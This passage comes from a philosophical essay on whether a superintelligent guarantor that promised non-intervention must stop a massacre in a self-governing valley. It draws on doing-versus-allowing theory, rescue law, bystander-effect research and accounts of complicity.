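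Ingmar Persson doubts that anything justifies this special status. He calls it "repulsive moral self-indulgence" to care more about one's own violations of rights than about everyone else's. Unruh's sketch of an answer is that people have special obligations to those they have wronged by putting them at risk. If so, the guarantor should give priority to the 8,000 because it endangered them, not because it wants a clean record.

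Good intentions do not seem to remove the obligation. Unruh thinks the poisoner must still save the victim first even if the teapot was the only safe place to hide the poison from somebody worse. Similarly, a guarantor that took the rifles to keep the peace is still responsible for the risk it created. Her explanation fits this version of the poisoning case less well, since it is not obvious that an innocent poisoner has wronged anyone.

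The rifles also differ from the tea because poison works without anyone else's decision, whereas taking the rifles led to harm only because the militia chose to attack. But MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, describe a trader who could sell weapons to a dictator, knowing that the dictator will use them to murder civilians and will buy from a competitor if the trader refuses. They think the trader should still refuse, and infer that people can do harm through the decisions of others. Confiscating a victim's weapons is less direct than arming a killer, though a guarantor that knew the militia's plans when it took the rifles would be in a similar position to the arms trader.

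So if the guarantor disarmed the 8,000, they have a stronger claim to rescue, and its promise must outweigh that stronger claim. Like the poisoner, the guarantor would not be justified in killing a bystander to put right what it did, but it can disable the militia's weapons without hurting anyone.

### What courts have made of earlier conduct

English and American courts generally impose no duty to rescue a stranger, but they make exceptions for people whose earlier conduct has changed the situation. The best-known English case is *R v Miller* (1983). James Miller, who was squatting in a house, fell asleep with a lit cigarette and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to another room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld his conviction for arson. Lord Diplock held that a person who realises he has created a danger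 can be criminally liable for failing to do what he can to counteract it.

A guarantor that disarmed the minority in good faith and later saw the militia gathering is in much the same position as Miller when he woke to the fire. Unlike a fire, which spreads by itself, a massacre needs killers. That difference is a reasonable objection to convicting the guarantor of murder, but a poor reason for it to do nothing.

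The rules about taking charge of someone are more relevant to the shield. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, someone who takes charge of a helpless person must use reasonable care while that person is in their charge. The helper may stop, but not if stopping leaves the person worse off than before the helper took charge. A guarantor that switched off its shield would only be returning the villagers to their earlier position if they had not relied on it. If they had sold their rifles, let their shelters decay, or stayed in the Valley when they could have left, they would be worse off than before.

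The US Supreme Court used a similar comparison in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989). Joshua DeShaney was four when his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. County social workers had suspected the abuse for about two years, and the authorities had once taken him into temporary custody, then returned him to his father. The court held, by six votes to three, that the state's failure to protect him did not violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The majority said that a constitutional duty to protect someone arises when the state restrains that person's liberty, as it does with prisoners. It added that the state had not created the danger or made Joshua more vulnerable to it, and that returning him left him no worse off than if the state had never acted.

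This reasoning helps a guarantor that has only watched the Valley, but not one that made the minority more vulnerable by taking their rifles, or kept them within the militia's reach by sealing the borders. The decision is also a weak guide to morality, because the court was deciding what the Constitution guarantees. It left open whether the state had a duty to Joshua under ordinary tort law.

Justice William Brennan's dissent is closer to the case of the missing peacekeepers. Wisconsin had set up a child-protection system. Neighbours, doctors and the police reported their suspicions to it and could then assume that the county would act. Brennan argued that a state that cuts off other sources of help and then refuses to help cannot disclaim responsibility for the result.

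A California appeals court applied a related idea to private citizens in *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983). A man was threatening Darrell Soldano in a bar. Another customer ran across the road to a second bar and asked the bartender there to call the police or let him use the telephone. The bartender refused both, and the man shot and killed Soldano. The court held that the bartender had a duty either to make the call or to permit it.

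The bartender could have fulfilled this duty by stepping aside, but a guarantor that persuaded the neighbours to disband their armies years ago cannot, because those armies can't be re-formed in a morning. The guarantor is responsible for being the only possible rescuer.

### A guarantor that can no longer act

The guarantor that rewrote its own code can still be blamed for making itself unable to intervene. Nobody can be required to do the impossible, so it is excused for failing to disable any rifles on the morning of the massacre, but this doesn't excuse its earlier decision to rewrite the code. Similarly, if a lifeguard takes a sleeping pill before his shift and a swimmer drowns, he is at fault for taking the pill, even though he could do nothing while he was asleep.

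Whether the rewrite was wrong depends largely on what the guarantor ought to have done if it had kept its power. Unruh considers someone who expects to face a hard choice about whether to press a button, and who can disable the button in advance. Disabling it seems wrong if pressing it would be right, but permissible if pressing it would be wrong, since this removes only a wrong option. By the same reasoning, if the guarantor ought to break its promise in order to stop a massacre, it ought not to have made itself unable to do so. If it ought to keep its promise, the rewrite was not wrong, but the promise already justifies standing by, and the guarantor's incapacity adds nothing to that justification.

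This may be too quick, because the guarantor had to decide under uncertainty. The assembly might not have trusted a promise that the guarantor could break, and living without fear of a superintelligence is a real benefit. But if there was a one-in-a-thousand chance of a massacre of 8,000 people, and the guarantor would otherwise have saved them all, the rewrite led to eight more deaths on average. That might be defensible if nothing else would have reassured the assembly. It is much harder to defend if the militia was already arming, or if the guarantor could have given up every power except a narrow one to stop massacres.

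By McMahan's factors, the rewrite itself seems to be a way of allowing harm, because the protection the guarantor withdrew was its own and was not yet operating. The guarantor resembles the man who phones his accountant, since it acted in advance to make sure its help would never arrive. This moves the decision to let people die from the morning of the massacre to the day of the rewrite, when the guarantor may have known less about the danger.

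The guarantor may also have duties after the rewrite if it can still talk to people outside the Valley. It could tell the neighbours that they can no longer count on it, or ask its engineers to restore its old code. If asking would be enough to get its old code back, it is hardly incapable of helping. Keeping quiet would resemble the poisoner's failure to warn, although the guarantor has removed a protection rather than created a threat.

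A deep enough rewrite of the guarantor might leave nobody to answer for the decision. Unruh holds that an agent can let itself do harm only if it is identifiably the same agent that acted earlier, though a government can meet this condition even when all its members have changed. A guarantor that keeps its memories, role and promise probably meets it too. If the rewrite effectively replaced the guarantor with a different agent, the complaint would be against the earlier one.

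### Can a ruler be a bystander?

So far the guarantor's responsibility has depended on particular things it did. In 2005 the American legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule made a more general argument that would apply to almost everything a government leaves undone. They argued that if each execution deterred eighteen murders, a government would be morally obliged to execute murderers, and it could not object that executions are acts while failures to deter murder are only omissions.

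The first part of Sunstein and Vermeule's argument is that a government always has some policy on crime. It might choose prison sentences alone, or prison sentences and executions. If it knows that prison sentences alone will lead to more murders, choosing them is as much an action as choosing both. Sunstein and Vermeule imagine an absolute monarch who defines homicide, sets the limits of self-defence and fixes the punishments, but who claims a private person's freedom not to get involved when her subjects kill each other. They think this claim makes no sense, because the killers made their decisions partly in response to her rules.

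The second part is that the usual reasons for treating omissions leniently do not apply to a government, even if it can omit to act. A general duty to help would take away much of the room private people need to live their own lives, but officials lose no comparable freedom when citizens ask them to prevent murder.

Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, replies that a government's special duties do not make the murders it fails to deter morally equivalent to executions. She accepts that government is a distinctive kind of moral agent, but objects that Sunstein and Vermeule have to abandon a second distinction, between doing wrong on purpose and doing it recklessly or even knowingly. The state kills on purpose when it executes someone, but not when it fails to deter a murder. She adds that executions are punishments, which can be unjust for reasons unrelated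 to the number of deaths.

Only part of this reply helps the guarantor, which knows that people will die but does not aim at their deaths. On Steiker's view, its conduct is therefore not equivalent to the militia's. But she objects to a supposed duty to kill some people to save others. Disabling the militia's weapons kills and punishes nobody, so her objection gives the guarantor no reason not to do it.

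*Doing, Allowing, and the State* disputes the first part of Sunstein and Vermeule's argument by separating the act/omission distinction from the distinction between doing and allowing harm. A driver who has accidentally mounted the pavement must turn the wheel to avoid killing a pedestrian, but if he fails to turn it and hits the pedestrian, he still does harm. Likewise, the state does plenty under both packages of policy, but it seems to do harm to people only under the one with executions. The paper also argues that failing to prevent something is not the same as authorising it, especially when one holds back out of respect for people's rights.

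That last point is the best one for the guarantor, which holds back because it promised to respect the Valley's self-government. But self-government does not include a right to massacre a minority, so the promise explains the general policy of staying out better than it explains standing by during the killing. Lee's view in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* is stricter on governments than either reply. Lee argues that when innocent people die as a result of a state's policy choices, the state is not absolved of responsibility merely because it allowed the harm rather than caused it, or foresaw it rather than intended it.

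Sunstein and Vermeule's argument applies more fully to the guarantor the more it actually controls. If it decides who may enter the Valley, what weapons people may own and whether they may leave, it is like the monarch, and its promise is one more of its rules. If it has the power to control the Valley but controls nothing there, the monarch is a poor comparison, because the Valley makes its own laws. Power alone cannot turn every omission into an act of government, or a superintelligence would be governing every place it could conquer. The second part of the argument would still apply, since a one-second rescue takes away little of the guarantor's freedom.

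### When every act has vast effects

Sunstein and Vermeule make it hard for a powerful agent such as a superintelligence to justify doing nothing, but MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the usual distinction between doing and allowing harm makes it hard to justify any action. Even a drive to the supermarket slightly alters other people's journeys, and a small delay can change which child a couple conceives. That child will affect other people, some of whom will then have different children too. Over the centuries, the drive may cause a huge number of deaths and prevent about as many.

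These unknown effects would roughly cancel out if harms and benefits counted equally, but on the usual view, reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to benefit people or to prevent harm. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the driver to someone who can win a dollar by rolling magic dice that will either save a life or kill someone. On the usual view, rolling them would be wrong. It seems to follow that people should do as little as possible. Sealing oneself off from the world doesn't solve the problem, because preparing to do so also has effects.

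The argument would count against rescuing the 8,000, because some of their descendants will do terrible things. It would also count against making the promise, since negotiating with the assembly affected the future too. MacAskill and Mogensen use the absurdity of paralysis to challenge the distinction, not to recommend paralysis. They think the most promising way to avoid that conclusion is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. A guarantor with that duty could not easily justify ignoring a massacre, though it would have to consider how breaking its word might affect later generations.

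They discuss, but do not accept, the objection that an act is justified despite its unforeseeable harms if it leaves nobody worse off in expectation and makes at least one person better off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Unruh's later reply to the argument also depends on whether the agent's behaviour raises anyone's risk in advance. Judging the guarantor by foreseeable risk would keep it from being paralysed by what the descendants of the 8,000 might do, but would not excuse it for disarming the 8,000 when it could see that the militia was keeping its rifles.

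## The duty to rescue when rescue costs almost nothing

A guarantor that never took anyone's rifles or sealed any borders may still owe the 8,000 a rescue, simply because they are about to die and it can save them. The best-known argument for such a duty dates from 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had left at least nine million refugees from East Bengal destitute. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) asks what people in rich countries owed the refugees. He compares people in rich countries to a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. The passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a child's death.

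Singer gives a strong and a moderate version of the general duty. On the strong version, people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. On the moderate version, they ought to prevent something very bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer believes the strong version, which seems to require the well-off to give until giving more would cause them as much suffering as it relieved. He offers the moderate version to readers who find that excessive, and thinks that following it would also transform their lives.

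T. M. Scanlon's Rescue Principle, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is closer to what most people already believe. Under this principle, it is wrong not to prevent something very bad or relieve someone's dire plight when doing so would take "only a slight (or even moderate) sacrifice". Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. A drowning child has a far stronger objection to a rule that lets passers-by walk on than a passer-by has to a rule that requires a rescue that may ruin a suit.

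The wording of the principle matters once the rescuer has made a promise. Singer counts doing something "wrong in itself" as a sacrifice, so under his strong principle the promise excuses the guarantor only if breaking it would be about as bad as letting 8,000 people die. His moderate principle excuses the guarantor more easily, since any morally significant sacrifice cancels the duty, and a promise to 100,000 people is surely significant. But it would also let someone who had promised to meet a friend for lunch leave the child in the pond. Singer conceded in a later postscript that the moderate principle is too weak, although he was thinking of people who attach moral importance to fashionable clothes. Scanlon's principle concerns what the rescuer gives up, and a broken promise is mainly a loss to the people who relied on it.

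### The argument for rescue

With Scanlon's principle as a premise, the argument that the guarantor must step in is short:

1. The killing of 8,000 people is very bad.
2. The guarantor can prevent it.
3. Preventing it would take at most a moderate sacrifice from the guarantor.
4. It is wrong for an agent not to prevent something very bad when this would take at most a moderate sacrifice.
5. So it is wrong for the guarantor not to prevent the killing.

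Nobody is likely to dispute the first premise. The second holds by stipulation, though "can" requires permissible means as well as physical power. A surgeon could save five patients by cutting up a sixth for organs, but hardly anyone thinks the surgeon has a duty to do so. The guarantor can rescue people without harming anyone, so only the broken promise could make its means impermissible. The third premise holds as far as time and effort go. Intervening would also damage the guarantor's record of keeping its word, but that record matters mostly because other people rely on it.

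The fourth premise is the controversial one. Some philosophers think the duty has limits that this premise leaves out, and a few deny any general duty to rescue. Even those who accept the premise can allow exceptions where rescuing one person would seriously wrong another. On this argument, the guarantor therefore has a pro tanto duty to stop the massacre, but the promise might outweigh it.

### Limits that protect the rescuer

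Most of the accepted limits on the duty protect the rescuer. The obvious one is cost, which is why nobody has to swim into a rip current for a stranger. Stephanie Collins argues in *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?* that only the net cost counts, so a rescuer who ruins a pair of shoes saving a child but gets a reward from the parents may have lost nothing. The guarantor's net cost is close to zero even without a reward.

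A few moral theories would excuse it anyway. One "satisficing" view, which asks people to do enough good rather than the most they can, never requires an agent to do more than about two-thirds of what is possible. The guarantor could then save 5,400 of the 8,000 and leave the rest to die, although saving everyone would take no more effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* includes the natural objection that such a view lets people withhold help when they have no reason to.

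Repeated demands are a more serious worry for human beings. Saving one life might take a day, but Collins points out that saving 20,000 lives at that rate would take almost 55 years, and she doubts that anyone can be morally required to do so much. *Zwolinski, the Drowning Child, and the Good Samaritan*, part of a debate between the libertarians Bryan Caplan and Matt Zwolinski, raises the same worry. Someone can rescue every drowning child they come across and still live a normal life, but a commitment to rescue every starving child in the world would take up their whole life.

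If stopping a massacre took one second, the guarantor could stop a million of them in under twelve days. Constant rescue would take little of its time, but would erode the Valley's independence. If the guarantor stopped a massacre today, a murder tomorrow and a brawl the day after, it would soon be policing people who never wanted it to. That is a reason to intervene only in the worst cases, which include massacres. Collins imagines Peter, who could save ten of a hundred drowning children before the cold became too dangerous for him. Peter must still save ten, even though the danger excuses him from saving the rest.

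Singer thinks that distance makes no moral difference in itself. The Oxford political theorist David Miller disagrees. In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, he argues that the duty normally arises only between people who are physically close. Someone nearby is often the only person who can help. Rescuer and victim also encounter each other as human beings, often exchanging words or looks. And people claim control over the space around them, which gives them some responsibility for what happens in it.

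That last reason gives the guarantor some support, since it has renounced control over the Valley. But Miller allows for exceptions. If a drone operator sees someone in peril through a remote camera and no other drone is in the area, the operator may have a duty to help from any distance. The guarantor is in much the same position. Miller also defends the limit by arguing that a duty to help people everywhere could severely restrict the rescuer's freedom, but a rescue that takes one second would not do that.

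The duty to attempt a rescue can be weaker when the attempt will probably fail. Collins suggests that the required chance of success should fall as the stakes rise, so that someone might have to fire a rocket at an asteroid heading for Earth even if the rocket would probably miss. The guarantor would certainly stop the massacre if it tried, but it cannot be sure of the long-term effect of breaking its word.

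Miller would give this doubt little weight. In his example, a man on his way to direct a famine relief operation passes a drowning child. If he stops, he will miss the weekly plane and the operation will stall, yet Miller thinks he must stop. Consequentialists can reasonably object that he should keep going if stopping means many more people would certainly starve. The guarantor has a weaker case for passing by than the relief worker does, because it would be leaving 8,000 people to die for benefits that are much harder to predict.

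The last of these limits is the rescuer's right to lead its own life. Many philosophers think people may give extra weight to their own projects, and Singer is unusual in rejecting this. Stopping the massacre would hardly disturb the guarantor's projects, unless keeping its word is one of them. Even if it is, few people would admire a man who let the child drown to protect his reputation for being on time.

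### Costs to the people rescued

According to Collins, harm to the person in danger also counts. If a clumsy swimmer would give the drowning toddler a concussion, that is a reason to let a better swimmer go first. In the Valley, almost all the losses from a rescue would be of this kind. The community would lose some self-government and its assurance that the guarantor will always stay out, while the guarantor would give up almost nothing.

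For the 8,000, survival matters more than self-government, since they can't govern themselves if they are dead. It is harder to account for the other 92,000 residents. Collins considers only the rescuer and the rescued when she asks whether a rescue is too burdensome to be a duty, but she accepts that other considerations can defeat the duty once it exists. A defence of the guarantor based on the Valley's independence therefore has to rest on the interests of the 92,000, whom nobody is trying to kill.

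### Is rescue only charity?

The Canadian libertarian Jan Narveson (2003) argues in *We don't owe them a thing!* that people must not harm distant strangers but have no moral duty to help them. Gilabert (2006), in *Basic Positive Duties of Justice and Narveson’s Libertarian Challenge*, reconstructs and criticizes his reasoning. Narveson starts from the fact that people want different things, and concludes that everyone has a reason to accept a moral rule only if it works to everyone's advantage. A ban on coercion passes this test, but in his view a rule that forces people to help strangers does not, so helping is at best a virtue, even when it comes at "no grievous cost".

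Libertarianism of this kind suits the guarantor better than any other view, because the guarantor then has no duty to rescue and has voluntarily committed to staying out. Davis (2023) defends a similar minimalism, on which people have no obligation to contribute to aid unless they voluntarily took one on. But this libertarianism also implies that someone who walks past the drowning child in Singer's pond violates no duty. Collins reports that Narveson accepts this, although even he thinks the passer-by has done something very bad.

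Narveson's test also works badly between humans and a superintelligence. Gilabert notices that Narveson sometimes requires a rule to benefit everyone and sometimes only requires it to benefit somebody and harm nobody. A duty to rescue people at no loss to oneself passes the weaker test, if we ignore the militia's loss of a power it had no right to use. It fails the stronger test because a superintelligence that never needs rescuing gains nothing from it. But the superintelligence might also gain nothing from a rule against killing humans, if humans could neither threaten it nor give it anything it wanted. The reasoning that exempts it from rescuing the minority would then also permit it to massacre them.

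The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that easy rescue is a duty and not only charity. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he distinguished giving people a windfall from keeping them at their normal level of well-being. Pulling a child out of a pond leaves the child no better off than an hour earlier, so the rescue is not a windfall. According to Patricia Smith's *Feinberg and the Failure to Act* (2005), he concluded that criminal law may properly hold a chance bystander liable for not rescuing a stranger in serious danger when the rescue would be easy.

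Feinberg also answers the objection that no clear line separates easy rescues from heroic ones. He says the law can limit punishment to people who fail to make clearly easy rescues, and leave alone everyone in the uncertain middle. The guarantor's case is about as clear as a case of easy rescue can be. Feinberg's claim that the bystander harms the victim is more doubtful, since on most accounts of doing and allowing, a bystander only allows the harm. But his reply to the charity argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a person can have a right to be helped by a bystander who didn't cause the danger.

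Others object only to enforcing the duty by law. Melkevik (2018), in *Against Samaritan Laws*, says people should obviously save drowning children but thinks laws requiring it would be inefficient. He follows Adam Smith, who compared beneficence to the ornament on a building and justice to the pillar that holds it up. Even if Melkevik is right about criminal law, his argument does not make it permissible to let a child drown.

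### What the law punishes

Common-law countries mostly side with Melkevik. In a 1970 English case about young offenders who had damaged a yacht, Lord Reid, a House of Lords judge, said that "mere accidental propinquity" does not require anyone to go to a stranger's aid. He added that there might be a moral duty to help, but that it was not practical to make it a legal one. Some American states have passed exceptions, though Melkevik calls Vermont's law toothless because its maximum penalty is a $100 fine.

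An agreement can create a duty to act. Melkevik discusses *R v Pittwood* (1902), in which a railway gatekeeper went to lunch without closing the gate at a level crossing, and a train hit a cart and killed a man. The court convicted the gatekeeper of manslaughter because he was employed to close the gate. A passer-by who saw the open gate could have walked on without committing a crime. The guarantor, unlike the gatekeeper, agreed not to intervene.

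Many civil-law countries punish failure to rescue. Article 223-6 of the French Penal Code applies to anyone who deliberately fails to prevent a serious crime, or a lesser offence against someone's bodily integrity, when able to do so "by his immediate action, without risk to himself or to third parties". The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €75,000, or seven years and €100,000 if the victim is under fifteen. The article also punishes anyone who deliberately fails to help someone in peril. Its wording would closely fit a human with the guarantor's powers.

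Section 323c of the German Criminal Code has a lower maximum penalty, one year in prison or a fine, but its wording is more relevant to the promise. It requires people to help in accidents and emergencies when they can reasonably be expected to, in particular when they can do so without substantial danger and "without breaching other important duties". A human guarantor could argue that the promise was such a duty, but it is hard to imagine a court deciding that keeping it was important enough to justify leaving people to die.

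European countries sometimes enforce these laws, though Melkevik says they do not normally do so. When a man collapsed in a bank lobby in Essen in 2016, several customers stepped over him to reach the cash machines, and he later died. Investigators identified them from security footage, and a court fined them several thousand euros.

German lawyers also use the word "guarantor" for people such as parents, who have a legal duty to prevent harm and can be guilty of killing by omission. The superintelligence in the Valley is called a guarantor because it guarantees an agreement, so the name does not give it a parent's duty. States have a wider duty under the Genocide Convention, but that treaty was not written with machines in mind.

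### How everyone's duty becomes one agent's

When several people on a beach could save a drowning swimmer, it is not obvious which of them must do it. Miller thinks the duty belongs at first to the whole group, whose members must find a fair way to assign the task, perhaps by drawing straws. Whoever draws the short straw then has an individual duty to attempt the rescue. Miller considers this a duty of justice, which means that the swimmer has a right to be rescued and that others may enforce the duty. For example, a non-swimmer may threaten to throw a reluctant rescuer's expensive camera into the sea.

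The duty to rescue is harder to settle when other people refuse to do their share. Suppose five people could each save one of five victims, and four walk away. Miller holds that justice requires the fifth to save only one victim. She may also have a humanitarian duty to save the others, but she would not wrong them if she didn't. The philosopher Liam Murphy similarly limits people's duties to what they would have to do if everyone else did their part. A common objection is that if two people could save a life by paying $10 each and one refuses, Murphy's view permits the other to let the victim die rather than pay $20.

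Collins deals with refusals better. Ash has broken his leg, and his housemate Brandy is the best person to take him to hospital, but she would rather watch television and nobody can change her mind. Their neighbour Cara knows this. Collins thinks Brandy still has a duty to take him, since people cannot escape a duty by not wanting to perform it, but that Cara now has a strong duty too. When Cara decides what to do, she has to treat Brandy's refusal as a fact about the situation, like a blocked road.

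These disagreements do not affect the guarantor as long as nobody else can stop the massacre, because its fair share is then the whole rescue. Most other people in the Valley cannot stop the militia, and Miller says that a rescuer may treat actively hostile bystanders as obstacles rather than partners. On his view, the 8,000 therefore have a right to the guarantor's help unless its promise defeats that right. Nobody is strong enough to force a superintelligence to help them, but that does not cancel the right.

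Suppose a neighbouring state could send troops but refuses. On Miller's view, the guarantor might then have only a humanitarian duty to do what the neighbour would not. It would be strange for the neighbour's indifference to weaken the guarantor's duty. Collins's view is more plausible here, because the 8,000 need help just as badly whether the neighbour is unable or unwilling to help.

### The witnesses to the Genovese murder

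People often fail to help when others could do so instead. One explanation, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, is that each bystander feels less responsible when others are present. Interest in the idea grew out of the murder of Kitty Genovese near her home in Queens, New York, on 13 March 1964. Two weeks later, the *New York Times* reported that 38 neighbours had watched for more than half an hour and that none had called the police during the attack. Melkevik still told much the same story in 2018.

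The story is largely false. In 2007 the psychologists Rachel Manning, Mark Levine and Alan Collins reviewed the evidence, including the trial records, and found no support for the claim that 38 people had watched and done nothing. Most of the neighbours who noticed anything heard screams but did not see a stabbing. One man shouted from his window, and Moseley ran off for a time. The second attack happened inside a building, where very few people could have seen it. One witness later said that his father had called the police after the first attack, and a neighbour, Sophia Farrar, held Genovese as she lay dying. In 2016 the *Times* acknowledged that its report had grossly exaggerated the number of witnesses and what they had perceived. But some neighbours did behave badly, including one who opened his door during the second attack, saw what was happening and closed it again.

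The experiments that the murder inspired are better evidence than the newspaper story. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané published a study in which New York University students sat alone in separate rooms and discussed college life over an intercom. One of the other speakers, actually a recording, mentioned being prone to seizures and later began to choke and plead for help. The researchers varied how many people each student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

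| Who the student thought could hear the seizure | Reported it before the victim fell silent | Reported it within six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | 85% | 100% |
| The student and one other person | 62% | 85% |
| The student and four other people | 31% | 62% |

The three groups contained only 52 students in total, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The students who failed to report the seizure were still troubled by it. Many had trembling hands or sweating palms when the experimenter came in, and Darley and Latané thought they were still trying to decide what to do.

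Later research supports the bystander effect but limits it. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues combined results from more than 7,000 participants and found that the presence of bystanders reduced helping overall, though less so in dangerous emergencies. In a 2019 study, Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present. Each person in a larger crowd may be less likely to help, but the victim may still be more likely to get help because more people are there to give it.

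Diffusion of responsibility can make a human bystander less blameworthy. Someone in a crowd may honestly believe that another person has already called for help, or may take everyone else's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. The guarantor can believe neither, because it knows that the militia is killing people and that nobody else is coming. It is in the position of the students who thought that they alone could hear the seizure, all of whom went for help. If the guarantor runs as thousands of copies, each might be tempted to leave the rescue to another, but copies that can consult one another in a fraction of a second don't need to guess who will act.

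## What makes a bystander complicit

If the guarantor had a duty to rescue the 8,000, it was wrong to stand by, but that doesn't necessarily mean it had a part in the killing. Philosophers have tried to explain what connects accomplices to a wrong by looking at what they cause, what they intend, and what they fail to say.

### Contributing to a wrong

The Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that a courageous person may be unable to keep a lie out of the world, but can refuse to let it come in through him. This suggests that people can be implicated in a wrong without making any difference to it. The Oxford legal philosopher John Gardner denies this. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), he argues that principals, who commit a wrong themselves, and accomplices both make a difference to the world. Accomplices do so by affecting what the principal does.

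On this view, an accomplice to a killing is not a killer, because killing means causing a death other than through someone else's killing. A parent who locks a toddler in the house without food and leaves for a month kills the child, while a parent who fails to stop someone else from poisoning the child is at most complicit. The guarantor is connected to the deaths through the militia's killings, so it is not a killer either, however certain the deaths were.

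Gardner thinks that merely failing to prevent a wrong can be enough for complicity, since avoiding wrongdoing is everyone's business. He accepts that people usually look for something more active before calling someone an accomplice, and explains this by efficiency. Most people are better at avoiding their own wrongs than at preventing other people's. They often don't know what others are planning, and stepping in is usually harder and achieves less than refusing to help.

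That explanation counts against the guarantor. The guarantor knows exactly what the militia is doing and can prevent thousands of murders in a second. Only the militiamen are as well placed to prevent them, and they have already decided to kill. Gardner thinks freedom matters mainly to how much complicity the law should punish, so appealing to the Valley's freedom would probably do little for the guarantor's defense. When the wrong is an attack on people's freedom, as a massacre is, someone will be coerced whether or not an outsider steps in. So on Gardner's view the guarantor is probably complicit even if the militia never considered the guarantor's promise.

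In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin set a stricter test, which ties complicity to acts that contribute, or at least might contribute, to another's wrong. Overlooking a wrong, which they call connivance, may not meet this test. For example, a night porter who ignores a burglary connives at it, but if the burglars neither knew nor cared whether he was watching, he seems to have added nothing to it. By this standard, the guarantor connives at the massacre but may not be complicit in it.

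### Which omissions count

An obvious reply is that the porter's silence did contribute to the burglary, because omissions can be causes. If he had called the police, they might have caught the burglars. Likewise, if the guarantor had disabled the weapons, the 8,000 would have lived.

But if every omission of this kind were a contribution, there would be a great many accomplices, including any foreign power that could have occupied the Valley last year. Donohue points out more generally, in *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, that anyone who counts omissions as causes still has to explain which of them make people complicit.

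In 2005, the philosopher Sarah McGrath proposed that an omission causes an outcome only if it would have been normal for the agent to act, where "normal" covers what people are supposed to do as well as what they usually do. On this view, if a man promises to water his neighbour's plant and forgets, his failure to water it causes its death, but the same failure by everyone else on the street does not, even though any of them could have watered it.

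If promises alone determined what was normal, the guarantor's inaction would not be a cause of the massacre, because it promised to do nothing. A duty to rescue might still make intervention the normal thing to do. But then whether the guarantor contributed to the massacre by omission depends on whether it ought to have intervened despite its promise. Anyone who thinks the promise justified standing by will deny both that the guarantor wrongly failed to intervene and that it was complicit. Anyone who disagrees already has a very serious complaint against the guarantor, and calling it an accomplice adds little.

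It is hard to believe that the guarantor would have behaved much better if it had let a flood drown the 8,000 people instead of letting the militia kill them. There may be some difference, because murder victims are wronged as well as killed, and Gardner would say that wrongs are worth preventing for their own sake. But if complicity made the guarantor's inaction much worse, the difference would be large. So as long as the guarantor's promise had no effect on the militia, the right charge is failure to rescue rather than complicity.

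### Joining in

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that accomplices are linked to a wrong by their intentions. So many aircraft took part in the 1945 firebombing of Dresden that no single airman made much difference to the result. Kutz nevertheless holds each airman accountable for the destruction of the city, because each intended to do his part in it.

The guarantor has no such intention, so it is not complicit under Kutz's theory. An omission can still be a way of joining in. Donohue gives the example of a museum guard who deliberately fails to sound the alarm as a thief walks past. If the guarantor had agreed with the militia not to intervene, it would be like the guard. But its agreement was with the whole Valley, and was meant to protect the Valley from a superintelligence.

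The theory has more trouble with people who help without caring what they are helping. An arms dealer may want only to be paid and not care whether the rifles are ever fired, but he still looks like an accomplice if he knows the buyer plans to kill people with them. Kutz could reply that the dealer intends to supply the buyer and so takes part in the buyer's project, but that comes close to saying that knowingly helping is enough to make someone complicit. If it is, the guarantor is complicit once it knowingly gives the killers something they need, even if its intentions are good.

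### A duty to speak

Donohue thinks that theories of complicity based on causes and those based on intentions both miss an important kind of case. Suppose Benedict sits on the board of a company that he knows is doing serious wrong, and he says nothing to the other directors, the regulators or the press. He seems complicit even if nobody would have listened to him and he has no wish to support what the company is doing.

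Donohue explains this by arguing that people have duties concerning one another's moral reasoning, and that a person who fails in such a duty is complicit in the wrong it concerned. One such duty may be the duty to object, which the philosopher Jennifer Lackey defends. This duty applies even when the objection is unlikely to succeed, but it depends partly on the objector's social position, since speaking out is riskier for some people than others. The guarantor risks nothing by objecting, so it has less excuse for silence than anyone in the Valley.

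On this account, a superintelligence that says nothing about a massacre is complicit in it. The case is less clear if it condemns the massacre on every radio in the region but lets it continue. The condemnation seems to satisfy a duty to speak, but the superintelligence would then avoid complicity merely by making a broadcast.

Donohue has a partial answer, because conduct can express a view as well as words can. A getaway driver who argues against the robbery the whole way is still an accomplice, since by driving she acts as though the robbery were permissible. Perhaps the guarantor, by doing nothing, acts as though the massacre were permissible. But Donohue holds people responsible only for mistaken impressions they could reasonably be expected to notice and prevent. Everyone knows why the guarantor is holding back, so few people would take its inaction for approval.

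Under Donohue's theory, then, a silent guarantor is more clearly at fault than an outspoken one. That may be right, but it leaves out the complaint of a woman hiding from the militia in a cellar, which is that the guarantor could save her and won't, whether or not it speaks out.

### Serbia and Srebrenica

In its 2007 judgment on Serbia, the International Court of Justice found two differences between complicity in genocide and failure to prevent it, one in conduct and one in knowledge.

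| | Complicity in genocide | Failure to prevent genocide |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Giving aid or assistance to the killers | Not taking measures within the state's power |
| Knowledge | Awareness that genocide is under way or about to begin | Awareness of a serious danger of genocide, or reason to be aware of it |
| Serbia | Gave aid, but nobody proved that it had this knowledge | Violated its obligation |
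| The guarantor, if the same rules applied to it | Has the knowledge, but gave no aid | Would violate the obligation |

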